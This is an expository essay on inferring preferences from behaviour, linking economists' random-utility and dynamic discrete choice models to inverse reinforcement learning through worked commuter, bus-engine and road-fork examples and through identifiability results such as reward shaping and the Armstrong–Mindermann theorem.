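The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that the same stimulus feels stronger on some occasions than on others, and that people comparing two stimuli report whichever feels stronger at the time. The economist Jacob Marschak later turned this into a theory of choice called random utility, in which a person picks the option with the highest v(a) + ε(a), where v(a) is the option's value and ε(a) is a random term. Daniel McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972, published 1974) made the theory practical for economists. McFadden also used it to forecast ridership on San Francisco's new rail system.

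In Thurstone's theory the randomness is in the person's perception. Economists usually attribute it instead to what the observer doesn't know. The commuter knows that it is raining, that the bag is heavy today and that a friend will be on the 8:15 train, and maximises utility every morning taking all of this into account. The observer sees only the minutes and dollars each option takes, and so can only assign probabilities to the commuter's choices.

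To get the softmax rule, suppose that the ε's are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that ε is at most x is exp(−exp(−x/σ)). If ε(a) equals x, option a beats option b whenever ε(b) is less than x + v(a) − v(b). Multiplying these probabilities over all the rivals and averaging over x gives

P(a) = ∫ (1/σ) e^(−x/σ) exp(−S e^(−x/σ)) dx = 1/S, where S = Σ exp((v(b) − v(a))/σ)

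The sum S includes a itself, and 1/S is the softmax rule. Each ε has a standard deviation of about 1.28σ, so with σ = 5, the commuter's unseen reasons for or against an option are typically worth about 6.4 minutes of travel, or $1.60.

The best justification for the Gumbel distribution is that it produces a simple formula. McFadden and the psychologist John Yellott proved that no other distribution of independent errors generates the softmax rule in general, and Matějka and McKay note that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why errors should follow a Gumbel distribution. With two options, the choice of distribution makes little difference. Normal errors with the same standard deviation would put the commuter's probability of driving at 0.71 before the toll and 0.37 after it. With many options, though, normal errors require a computer to approximate an integral, which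 takes a lot of computation if the program must repeat it for every state and every trial value of the preferences.

### Assuming as little as possible

Brian Ziebart and colleagues brought a different argument to IRL in 2008. Suppose the observer knows only that the commuter's journey takes 42 minutes on average, and that the car takes 36 minutes, the train 45 and the bus 50. The commuter could be taking the car a third of the time and the train otherwise, or the car four times in seven and the bus otherwise. Both would produce this average, so the observer has no grounds for ruling out the bus or the train.

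Ziebart and colleagues followed the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who in 1957 recommended choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the data. Entropy is −Σ P(a) log P(a). It is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Maximising it subject to an average travel time, with θ as the Lagrange multiplier, gives log P(a) = constant − θ × time(a), or

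P(a) ∝ exp(−θ × time(a))

This is the softmax rule again. An average of 42 minutes requires θ to be about 0.048, which gives shares of 46 percent for the car, 30 percent for the train and 24 percent for the bus. If the observer also matches the average cost, there is a second multiplier, the weight on dollars. Together these multipliers make up the inferred reward function. IRL researchers call quantities like time and cost "features", and the method finds the weights that make the model's average features equal the demonstrator's.

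The randomness here comes from the observer's caution and requires no assumption about the commuter's mind. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, instead assumes that a person of limited ability falls short of the best option by some average amount, and then chooses the highest-entropy distribution with that average shortfall. This gives the softmax rule, with exactly one noise scale for each shortfall. The commuter with σ = 5 takes the worse option 27 percent of the time and loses 5 units when they do, so their average shortfall is 1.34 units.

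In this version, the prediction after the toll depends on whether σ or the shortfall stays constant. The gap between the options is now only 3 units. If σ is still 5, the commuter drives 35 percent of the time. If the shortfall is still 1.34, the commuter drives 45 percent of the time, making the wrong choice more often because each wrong choice now loses less utility. The derivation doesn't establish which of the two is a stable trait of the person.

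### Costly attention

Matějka and McKay start from a person who doesn't know exactly what each option is worth and can find out at a cost. The commuter could check the traffic, look up train delays or ask a colleague. They measure information by how much it reduces the entropy of the person's beliefs, which is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the person would have to ask. Each unit costs λ. The person decides what to ask and how much, and then picks the option that looks best. If v(a) is the true value of option a, the best strategy leads to

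P(a) = P⁰(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ P⁰(b) exp(v(b)/λ)

P⁰(a) is the probability of choosing option a, averaged over all the situations the person thinks possible. If the options look alike before any investigation, P⁰ is the same for all of them and cancels, which leaves the softmax rule with λ as the noise scale. The person makes mistakes only because avoiding them would take more effort than it is worth.

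When the options don't look alike in advance, prior beliefs bias the choice. Suppose long experience has given the commuter a P⁰ of 0.8 for the car, and λ is 5. On a morning when the car is 5 units better, the commuter drives with probability 0.92. On a morning when it is 3 units worse, the probability is still 0.69, compared with 0.35 under the plain softmax rule. So the effect of a toll should depend on whether the city announces it. An announced toll changes what the commuter believes before checking anything, so it lowers P⁰ as well as v. A toll that varies without notice affects the choice only to the extent that the commuter checks it.

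Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) extended the link beyond the softmax rule by proving a general equivalence between discrete choice models and rational inattention models. An observer therefore usually can't tell from choice frequencies in a single setting whether a person had reasons the observer couldn't see or simply wasn't fully attentive.

A change of setting might help tell these explanations apart. Suppose the commuter moves house and both journeys become twice as long and twice as expensive, so that the car is now 10 units better. If information is as hard to get as before, σ is still 5, and the commuter drives 88 percent of the time because there is more reason to check. But Matějka and McKay also mention a model by Christopher Sims in which people have a fixed capacity for information, so the commuter can't become more attentive when more is at stake, and the share stays at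 73 percent. The share also stays at 73 percent under random utility if the unseen reasons are things like comfort, which count for twice as much on a journey that is twice as long.

The task may affect σ too. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that steering a robot through a whole task can be much harder than saying which of two recorded attempts was better, so we would expect the same person to be noisier when demonstrating.

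### Choices over time

Harold Zurcher's decisions about bus engines call for a version of the rule that looks ahead. In his 1987 paper Rust added a Gumbel term to the reward of each action in each period, which Zurcher sees before he acts and the researcher never sees. The expected value of the best of several options with Gumbel terms has a simple formula, and putting it into the Bellman equation gives

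Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and choosing well afterwards, leaving out today's random term. The sum in the second line runs over actions. Researchers call this pair of equations the soft Bellman equation because the smooth log-sum replaces the maximum. Like the ordinary version, it has a unique solution. Applying the softmax rule to Q gives the probability of each action.

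In the toy example, where replacing a worn engine costs 11 in the first period and keeping it costs 8, the strict manager always replaced it. With σ = 2, Q is −60.9 for replacing a worn engine and −62.0 for keeping it, so the manager replaces it 63 percent of the time. The value of having a worn engine rises from −65 to −60 because the manager can now act on reasons that don't appear in the data, such as a mechanic's report that this engine will last.

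Rust also had to assume that, once the mileage is known, the random terms in one month don't help predict those in the next. This is not very realistic for engines, because one that a mechanic finds unusually sound in March will probably still be sound in April. Rawat and Rust count this assumption, along with the Gumbel distribution, among the restrictions that economists accept mainly to keep the computation manageable.

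The IRL version for sequences took two attempts. The 2008 method weighted each whole path through the MDP by its probability under the transition rules times exp(reward/σ). This works when actions have certain outcomes, but when outcomes are uncertain it makes people look fond of risk. For the commuter's car journey the weight is 0.8 × exp(−42/5) + 0.2 × exp(−72/5), which is the weight of a certain outcome worth −43.1. The car's real expected utility is −48. The method in effect treats a clear road as partly the commuter's choice, so it would predict that the commuter drives 88 percent of the time instead of 73.

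In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues corrected this with maximum causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the person's actions, not the randomness of traffic. Among policies that match the demonstrator's features, the one with the highest causal entropy is the softmax rule applied to Q, where Q satisfies the soft Bellman equation. Rawat and Rust conclude that the method is nearly the same as DDC with Gumbel errors.

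When the manager takes an action that has probability P, the random term attached to it averages −σ log P. This average is larger for unlikely actions because the manager takes them only when unseen reasons strongly favour them. Averaged over all actions, the random term equals σ times the entropy of the policy. Someone who maximises reward plus random terms therefore chooses each action with the same probability, and does as well on average, as someone who has no random terms but receives a bonus for unpredictability equal to σ times the entropy. For a worn engine, this bonus is 1.3 per period.

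The two fields also estimate the same weights when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Economists typically choose the weights that make the observed decisions most likely. The likelihood is highest when the model's average for every feature equals the average in the data, which is the condition Ziebart and colleagues imposed at the start.

The two explanations of the noise still have different implications for how to use the result. An engineer who gives the inferred costs to a machine may well remove the noise, and the machine then replaces every worn engine. If the economists' account is correct, the manager had good reasons for keeping 37 percent of those engines, and the machine's decisions don't reflect them. If the manager was just careless, the machine is an improvement.

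Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir took the second view in their 2007 method, Bayesian IRL. The method starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities from the demonstrator's actions. It also uses the softmax rule, but takes Q from the ordinary Bellman equation, so the demonstrator makes errors now but values each action as if all later choices will be perfect. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes both this version and one in which people take their own future errors into account. The two versions give different answers in the toy example.

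| How the manager values the future (σ = 2) | Value of a worn engine | Probability of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Expects to have good reasons for later choices (soft Bellman equation) | −60.0 | 0.63 |
| Expects to choose perfectly later (Bayesian IRL) | −65.0 | 0.68 |
| Expects to go on making errors | −67.8 | 0.70 |

In this example the manager has a choice only when the engine is worn. A manager who expects to choose well is more willing to keep a worn engine, because keeping it brings another choice next period, while one who expects to make errors replaces the engine more often to avoid having to choose. The differences are modest here, but they mean that the same record of replacements implies somewhat different costs under each version.

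### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose the railway adds a second train that leaves at the same time as the first, takes just as long and costs the same. Nobody has any more reason to give up driving than before. Yet the softmax rule now has two options worth −53, and the car's share falls from 0.73 to

e / (e + 2) = 0.58

Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, soon after Luce's book came out. Economists know it as the red bus and blue bus problem, after a version in which a city paints half its buses another colour and the model predicts that fewer people will drive. In random utility terms, the mistake is to assume that the errors are independent. The commuter's reasons for preferring the train today, such as a friend on board or snow on the road, are much the same for both trains.

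The problem is worse in robotics, where a person moving an arm or walking around a table chooses from a continuum of paths, most nearly identical to many others. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested this with 80 people recruited online, excluding three for inattention. One group chose between equally long paths to the left and right of an obstacle, and 47.5 percent went left. Another group saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The softmax rule predicted that 23 percent of this group would go left, but 41 percent did. This group had only 37 people, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap from the softmax prediction was statistically significant.

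The comparison between IRL methods also depends on which paths count as separate options. Suppose one road leads straight to the office, while another forks into two branches, and all three routes are equally good. Bayesian IRL predicts that half of the drivers will take the straight road, because it compares only the best route along each road. Maximum causal entropy predicts a third, because it gives equally good routes the same probability. Rawat and Rust see this equal treatment as an advantage, since otherwise a route's probability depends on how many forks lie along it. But if the two branches are just the left and right lanes of the same street, a half is surely the more accurate prediction.

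### Allowing for similar options

The classic repair is nested logit, in which the researcher sorts similar options into groups, or nests. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, used the approach in 1978 for people choosing a home, where houses in the same neighbourhood have a great deal in common. The value of a nest is

I = μ log Σ exp(v(a)/μ)

where the sum runs over the options in the nest and μ is a second noise scale, no larger than σ, for choices inside it. The person then chooses between nests by the softmax rule with the ordinary σ. For two identical trains, I = −53 + μ log 2. If μ is close to zero, the nest is worth no more than a single train and the car keeps its share of 0.73. If μ equals σ, the model goes back to the softmax rule and 0.58. With μ = 1 the car's share is 0.70.

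A small μ also corrects an implausible prediction. If the only options are the two trains, and one costs a dollar more but is otherwise identical, the softmax rule with σ = 5 predicts that the commuter will buy the more expensive ticket 31 percent of the time. With μ = 1 this falls to 2 percent, which is more plausible because people rarely get such an easy comparison wrong.

In nested logit, the modeller has to decide which options belong together. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, wanted a more flexible model because they found the independence property quite unrealistic for many choices. They used normal errors that can be correlated between options, and let preferences differ from person to person. Mixed logit, a popular later model, keeps the softmax rule for each person but lets the weights on time and money vary across the population.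 People who dislike driving then tend to like both trains, so a second train takes most of its passengers from the first.

For continuous paths, Bobu and colleagues divide each path's softmax weight by a measure of how many other paths resemble it. In their online experiment, this predicted that 47.5 percent would go left, consistent with the 41 percent they observed. It also changes what a robot learns. The softmax rule gives a demonstrated path with many close neighbours a low probability under every reward, so the robot learns too little from it and too much from a path with few neighbours.

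They then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug and inferred each person's preferences from a single demonstration. The program could compare the demonstration with only a sample of the possible paths. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, the corrected rule gave more consistent answers than the plain softmax rule when that sample was small, but the plain rule was more consistent when they pooled all 12 demonstrations. The corrected rule also depends on a list of features for judging similarity, and people may see similarities that aren't on the list.

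The costly attention model handles exact duplicates without having to group them. If the commuter knows that two trains are equally good, anything learned about one also applies to the other, and Matějka and McKay show that the commuter ignores the extra one. In their model, a new option can also make an old one more popular, which is impossible in any random utility model. For example, a new bus might lead the commuter to look up timetables and discover that the train is faster than expected.

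### The scale of noise and the scale of utility

If all of the commuter's utilities were ten times as large and σ were 50 instead of 5, every probability would be the same. Researchers can therefore infer only the ratio of utility to noise from choices, and they have to fix one of the two by convention. In the commuter example, a minute of travel is worth 1 unit, so σ is measured in minutes. IRL papers often fix σ at 1 instead, which would make the commuter's weights 0.2 per minute and 0.8 per dollar. Under both conventions, the commuter trades money for time at 25 cents per minute.

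The convention matters when someone compares people or settings. If another commuter's weights come out as 0.4 and 1.6, no one can tell from the choices whether that commuter cares twice as much about both time and money as the first, or cares the same amount and chooses with half the noise.

Even with the value of a minute fixed at 1, a single share isn't enough to determine the noise. Suppose the observer doesn't know w, the utility of a dollar. Without the toll the car is ahead by 9 − w, and a share of 0.73 means that this gap equals σ. Many pairs fit, but they disagree about the toll:

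| Utility of a dollar, w | Noise scale, σ | Share driving before the toll | Share driving after the toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.73 | almost 0 |

Once the observer also sees how the commuter responds to a different price, only one pair of values for w and σ fits. If the commuter drives on 71 of 200 mornings after the toll, w must be about 4 and σ about 5. This is much more precise than the result under the strict model, where a commuter who always drove revealed only that w was at most 9. The estimate is more precise because how often someone picks an option helps show how much better it is. But it depends on the error model, and would be wrong if the commuter became more careful when the toll arrived.

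Ghosal and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the noise scale σ separately. They tell people what reward to pursue, record their responses and find the value of σ that makes those responses most likely. In their experiments, they did this with four known rewards and five responses for each. They note that earlier IRL studies mostly used a fixed value, often 1, for every kind of feedback, and a wrong value can distort the inferred reward.

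### Risk aversion and the softmax rule

Some preferences change the spread of utilities as well as their order, and then a fixed noise scale can produce perverse predictions. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, give the example of a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. They use a standard utility function for money,

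U(x) = x^(1 − ω) / (1 − ω)

where a higher ω means more aversion to risk. Without noise, people with ω below 0.19 take the gamble and everyone else takes the $5. The more risk-averse someone is, the less often they should gamble.

With the softmax rule and σ = 1, the probability of gambling falls at first, from 87 percent at ω = 0 to 22 percent at ω = 0.75. It then rises to 33 percent at ω = 2 and 44 percent at ω = 5, because a high ω brings the utilities of the two options closer together. At ω = 5 they differ by only 0.22 units, so noise at σ = 1 outweighs the difference and the model predicts that either choice is almost equally likely.

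Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this reversal occurs for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier than the other, under this utility function and another common one, and with any independent errors added to utility. One observed choice frequency can therefore fit two different levels of risk aversion. The reversal also limits how high the model's estimates of risk aversion can be. Apesteguia and Ballester re-estimated risk aversion from an earlier experiment with 253 people. The standard model gave an average ω of 0.66, while a model without the reversal gave 0.75. Among the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87.

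They recommend a random parameter model, which adds the noise to ω instead of to the utilities. In this model, a person is slightly more cautious on some days than on others, and on each day picks whatever is best for that day's ω. Someone with a higher average ω then always gambles less often. Adding noise to the utilities can also make less patient people seem more willing to wait, but this reversal matters less in practice. In the same experiment, both models gave nearly identical estimates of how heavily people discount the future.

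### Errors that favour the worse option

Under the softmax rule, the option with the higher value is always the more likely choice. More noise brings the probabilities closer together but can't reverse their order. The rule therefore allows for random mistakes but not for a systematic bias strong enough to make people usually choose the worse option.

Suppose that after the toll the train is 3 units better, but the commuter still drives on 120 of 200 mornings out of habit. When the train is better, the softmax rule gives driving a share of at most one half, whatever the value of σ. An observer who trusts the rule has to conclude that the car is still the better option, which requires w to be below 3. The observer would then underestimate both how much the commuter cares about money and the effect of a higher train fare.

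Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with biases of this kind, such as short-sighted people who gave too little weight to later rewards. These simulated people followed the softmax rule, but their bias distorted the values they used in it. As a result, no positive setting of the rationality coefficient β (the inverse of σ) correctly describes their choices in terms of the true reward.

A researcher who knows about a bias can put it into the model. If the commuter underestimates the chance of a jam, the researcher can compute expected utility with the commuter's own probabilities. If the commuter has a habit of driving, the researcher can add a constant to the value of the car. Economists routinely include a constant for each option, which makes the model match the average share of people who choose that option in the data. But the researcher can't tell from the car's constant alone whether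 it stands for habit, comfort or a dislike of crowds, and each would have a different effect on how many people use a new bus.

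## What behaviour can reveal about preferences

Suppose the model of choice is right, so the demonstrator follows the softmax rule. The observer knows the noise scale σ, the discount factor γ, the transition probabilities and, from long enough records, the exact probability of every action in every state. The identification problem is whether this information determines the reward function. It doesn't, and the reward functions that remain possible can lead to opposite predictions once conditions change.

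### Why many rewards fit

Under the softmax rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values:

σ log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Behaviour therefore shows how much better one action is than another in the same state. It doesn't show how good either of them is, or how much of the difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from what happens later. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities of the actions in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers.

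For example, suppose a driver at a fork has γ = 0.9 and σ = 4. Turning left gives a reward of 0 and leads to junction A, which has a value of 10. Turning right gives a reward of 5 and leads to junction B, which has a value of 0. Only one road leaves each junction, so the driver has no further choices. The value of turning left is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the value of turning right is 5 + 0.9 × 0 = 5, so the driver turns left 73 percent of the time.

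A reward of 9 for turning left, 5 for turning right and nothing later fits this behaviour equally well. If the city reroutes the left road so that it also leads to junction B, the true reward makes turning left worth 0 and turning right still worth 5, so the driver will usually turn right. The alternative reward still assigns 9 to turning left, so it predicts no change. Two more rewards that fit the original behaviour give predictions in between.

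| Reward function | Left turn | Right turn | Junction A | Junction B | Turning left now | After rerouting | With a toll of 2 on the left turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 73% | 22% | 62% |
| Nothing paid at the junctions | 9 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 62% |
| Some of A's reward moved to the turn | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 73% | 47% | 62% |
| Nothing paid at the turns | 0 | 0 | 4.44 | 0 | 73% | 50% | 62% |

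All four belong to one family. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E is the average over possible next states s′. The new reward adds γh(s′) when the driver heads for s′ and subtracts h(s′) one period later, when the driver leaves it. After discounting, the two amounts cancel. Only −h(s) for the starting state is left over, and it is the same whatever the driver does. The second row of the table comes from setting h at 10 for junction A and 0 everywhere else.

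Engineers call this reward shaping and use it to give a learning program hints along the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that such hints never change which policy is best. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant, may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the MDP. The first result is convenient for an engineer who writes the reward, but it means that someone who infers the reward can't tell whether it contains shaping. Economists had run into the same obstacle, which Rawat and Rust trace in the DDC literature through Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994), and Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

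Cao and colleagues proved that for softmax behaviour in a given environment the family is complete. An observer can pick any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function then gives the states those values and produces the observed behaviour:

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

If v is zero everywhere, the reward is σ log π(a | s), which is −1.25 for turning left and −5.25 for turning right. This reward only copies the driver's policy, like the one that gave the bus manager 1 for replacing a worn engine, so its predictions stay the same even if the roads' destinations change.

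A strict maximiser's choices reveal even less, as with the commuter who always drove. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing every change to a reward that leaves a given task's optimal policies the same.

### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

The last column of the table is the same in every row. A toll of 2 lowers the reward for turning left by 2 under all four reward functions, so they still differ only by shaping. Shaping doesn't affect behaviour as long as the roads stay the same, so the observer can predict the effect of the toll without knowing which reward function is true. They can also work out that the option of turning right limits the driver's average loss to 1.36 units.

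But the rewards differ in how well off they imply the driver is to begin with. The trip is worth 10.25 under the true reward and 5.25 under the reward in the last row. The rewards also give different predictions about proportional changes. If a tax takes half of what the driver receives for turning left, the true reward predicts no effect, because the driver receives nothing for it, whereas the reward in the second row predicts that the share turning left will fall to 47 percent.

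Rawat and Rust report that Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) showed that important classes of counterfactual predictions hold under every reward that fits the data, while others depend on which reward the researcher picks. An economist may therefore be able to use the same data to forecast the effect of a fee but not the effect of a new road. The model fits past behaviour perfectly in both cases, so its fit doesn't show which predictions depend on the choice of reward.

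### Anchor actions

Economists usually fill the gap by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state, which supplies the n missing numbers. The chosen action is called an anchor or normalising action.

Suppose the observer knows that turning right at the fork gives a reward of 5, the road out of junction A gives 10 and the road out of B gives 0. Turning right is then worth 5 in total. The driver's behaviour shows that turning left is worth 4 more, or 9. Junction A accounts for 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the observer correctly infers that the left turn itself gives a reward of 0.

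If the observer instead assumes that the road out of A has a reward of zero, the same calculation gives a reward of 9 for turning left. These rewards, shown in the second row of the table, lead to a badly wrong prediction about the rerouting. Zero is a common anchor, and the observer could not detect the mistake using the data from the fork. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

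Some anchors are more believable than others. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serialised fiction, paying for access as they go and free to stop at any time. The researchers assumed that stopping is final and has a payoff of zero. This let them separate how much readers enjoyed an episode from how much they wanted to find out what came next, and then calculate the effects of other pricing schemes. They found that charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free would raise revenue. The anchor seems reasonable if readers who stop just do something else. It is less convincing if quitting on a cliffhanger feels worse than quitting after a resolution, since the payoff from stopping would then vary from state to state.

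Sometimes the whole reward is fairly obvious, and researchers can infer something else, such as people's beliefs. In another study that Rawat and Rust discuss, Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that a professional tennis player gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. This let them use the direction of players' serves to infer what the players believed about their chances. Without such an assumption, researchers usually have to suppose that people's beliefs match the true probabilities.

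### Observing the same person in two environments

An observer who sees what the driver does after the rerouting doesn't need an anchor. Let d be the reward for turning left minus the reward for turning right, and D the value of junction A minus the value of junction B. Before the change, the driver's behaviour shows that

d + 0.9D = 4

Afterwards both turns lead to B, so the junctions no longer affect the choice. The driver turns left 22 percent of the time, so d = −5 and therefore D = 10. With these two numbers, the observer can predict the driver's choice however the city connects the two turns to the two junctions.

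A second driver with the same rewards but less patience would work equally well. With γ = 0.5, that driver turns left half the time, which gives d + 0.5D = 0, and the solution is again d = −5 and D = 10.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version. Two environments with the same states and actions, and with discount factors γ and γ′, determine the reward up to a constant if the equation

h(s) − γ E₁[h(s′)] = k(s) − γ′ E₂[k(s′)] for every state and action

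has no solutions except those in which h or k is the same for all states. E₁ and E₂ are averages under the transition probabilities of the two environments. In the words of *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification is impossible if someone can shape the reward differently in each environment "in a way that makes the shaped reward functions identical". The condition usually holds when there are enough actions with different enough effects.

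Predicting behaviour doesn't always require the full reward. The fork has too few choices to satisfy the condition, since d and D don't determine how much the whole trip is worth. But the observer needs only d and D to predict the turns. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) studies such cases as well as full identification. It also proves that identification fails when no one can control some part of the state. The driver may hate rain, but no turn changes the weather, so the driver's choices don't reveal the dislike.

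The estimates are more precise when the environments differ more. With 200 trips before the rerouting and 200 after it, the observer can estimate D with a standard error of about 1. Suppose the city instead makes a small change, so that the left road leads to B on one trip in twenty and to A on the rest. In theory the data still determine D, but the standard error is now about 20, twice the size of D. Cao and colleagues note that using their theorem in practice depends on avoiding this problem, because real estimates always contain some error.

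Observing choices up to a deadline can provide some of the same information about rewards as observing a second environment. In the last period, only immediate rewards and any known final payoff affect the choice, so behaviour directly reveals the differences between immediate rewards. Earlier choices also depend on later rewards. Cao and colleagues, extending a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues, give conditions under which the change in behaviour as the deadline approaches determines the reward up to a constant. The reward must stay the same from period to period, and the demonstrator must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps. The observer also needs records of many separate runs up to the deadline, not just one long run.

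### Choosing what to observe

Some pairs of environments can be much more informative than others, so an observer who can choose environments should do so carefully. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) set aside differences between rewards that never affect behaviour, such as the choice of unit, and studied how to resolve the remaining ambiguity. They found that if the observer can watch the demonstrator in any environment, the number of environments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. Doubling the number of states therefore adds only a fixed number of environments.

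Most observers have fewer environments to choose from. A robotics laboratory can change the weight or friction of an object, for example, but each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. Villin and colleagues designed their active method, which did best in the transfer test described earlier, for this case. The program first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how strongly behaviour in each environment would respond to the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain, and selects the environment with the strongest response for the next demonstration. At the fork, for instance, more trips on the original roads would never help separate d from D, so the program would select a different layout.

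They proved that the transfer error across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, regardless of how many environments there are. In their simulations, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features given to the program in advance, and that the demonstrator follows the softmax rule with a known noise scale. If the demonstrator does worse than this rule predicts, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

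All these methods assume that the reward stays the same between environments. The two-environment theorem also assumes that the observer knows the noise scale in each. Both assumptions are easy to satisfy with simulated demonstrators. With people, a new road may also have a different view or make the driver less careful, and the observer will then count these effects as part of d or D.

### Adversarial IRL and the disabled ant

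In 2017 it seemed that restricting the form of the reward might let a program learn a transferable reward from a single environment. The idea built on generative adversarial imitation learning, a 2016 method by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon. This method trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the learner's, and trains the learner to produce actions that the classifier can't tell from the expert's. When the learner succeeds, the classifier gives every action a score of one half, so its scores are useless as a reward.

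Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the contest but built the classifier around the score

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

The last two terms have the form of shaping. h was meant to absorb any shaping and leave the real reward in g, which depends only on the current state.

They tested this on simulated experts. In small random MDPs, where the true reward was given in only one state, the method recovered that reward. A version whose reward could also depend on the action recovered a shaped reward, which did little better than choosing at random in a new environment. Their best-known test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. They disabled and shrank two of its legs, then trained it again using the inferred reward. It learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, scoring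 130.3 on average over five runs. The policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8, and an older adversarial IRL method scored about −44. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the inferred reward carried over much better than the copied behaviour but still achieved less than half the true reward's score.

The theory behind the method covers fewer cases than the ant experiment might suggest. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if actions have certain outcomes, the true reward depends only on the state, and all the environment's states are linked, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. Someone who always alternates between home and office fails this test. An observer could add 1 to every reward at home and subtract 1/γ from every reward at the office without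 affecting any choice. Cao and colleagues later showed that linked states aren't sufficient by themselves, and gave a more exact condition. If there is only one action in each state, for example, behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, however well the states are linked.

The restriction to states is a bigger problem for economists. Replacing a bus engine costs money and keeping it doesn't, so the reward has to depend on the action. At the fork, turning right has a reward of 5, and a method that allows rewards only at the junctions will infer the reward in the last row of the table. It then predicts that after the rerouting the driver will turn left half the time, when the true figure is 22 percent. Fu and colleagues also proved that only a reward that depends on the state alone can be safe under every change in the environment. This supports the restriction when the true reward has that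 form, but it doesn't show that people's rewards do.

### When the model of choice is unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the observer doesn't know this. A planner, in their terms, is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it can contain any mixture of good sense, bias and error. The observer has to infer both the planner and the reward from the policy they produce.

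An observer can't infer an agent's reward function from its policy without further assumptions. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can give the same policy whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the usual response to such a problem, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't help. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward.

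To see why, suppose the driver always turns left on the old roads and always turns right after the rerouting. A sensible explanation is that the driver has the true reward and plans well. Three much odder ones also fit:

- the driver wants nothing, and has a planner that produces these turns whatever the reward is;
- the driver considers only the immediate reward, which is 1 for whichever turn the driver in fact takes and 0 for the other;
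- the driver tries to get the lowest immediate reward, which is −1 for the turn the driver takes and 0 for the other.

All three odd explanations are about as short as an explanation can be. For any explanation that fits the driver's behaviour, a tiny program can recover the driver's policy by applying the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy, and each of these three consists of the policy plus a few extra lines.

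In a fourth rival explanation, the driver hates everything they like in the sensible one and always picks the worst plan available. Describing it takes only two extra minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell a reward from its exact opposite.

Observing more environments doesn't help either, which is where this problem differs from reward shaping. A driver who maximises the true reward and one who minimises its negative make the same turns on every possible road. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict everything the driver will do. Someone who only wants to forecast traffic doesn't need to know which explanation is right. But if a machine meant to help the driver picked the wrong one, it would do the opposite of what it should, and an economist who made the same error would mistake a loss for a gain.

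They also used a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how large the losses could be. Whatever policy a machine follows with no information about the reward, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss for any policy under any reward function.

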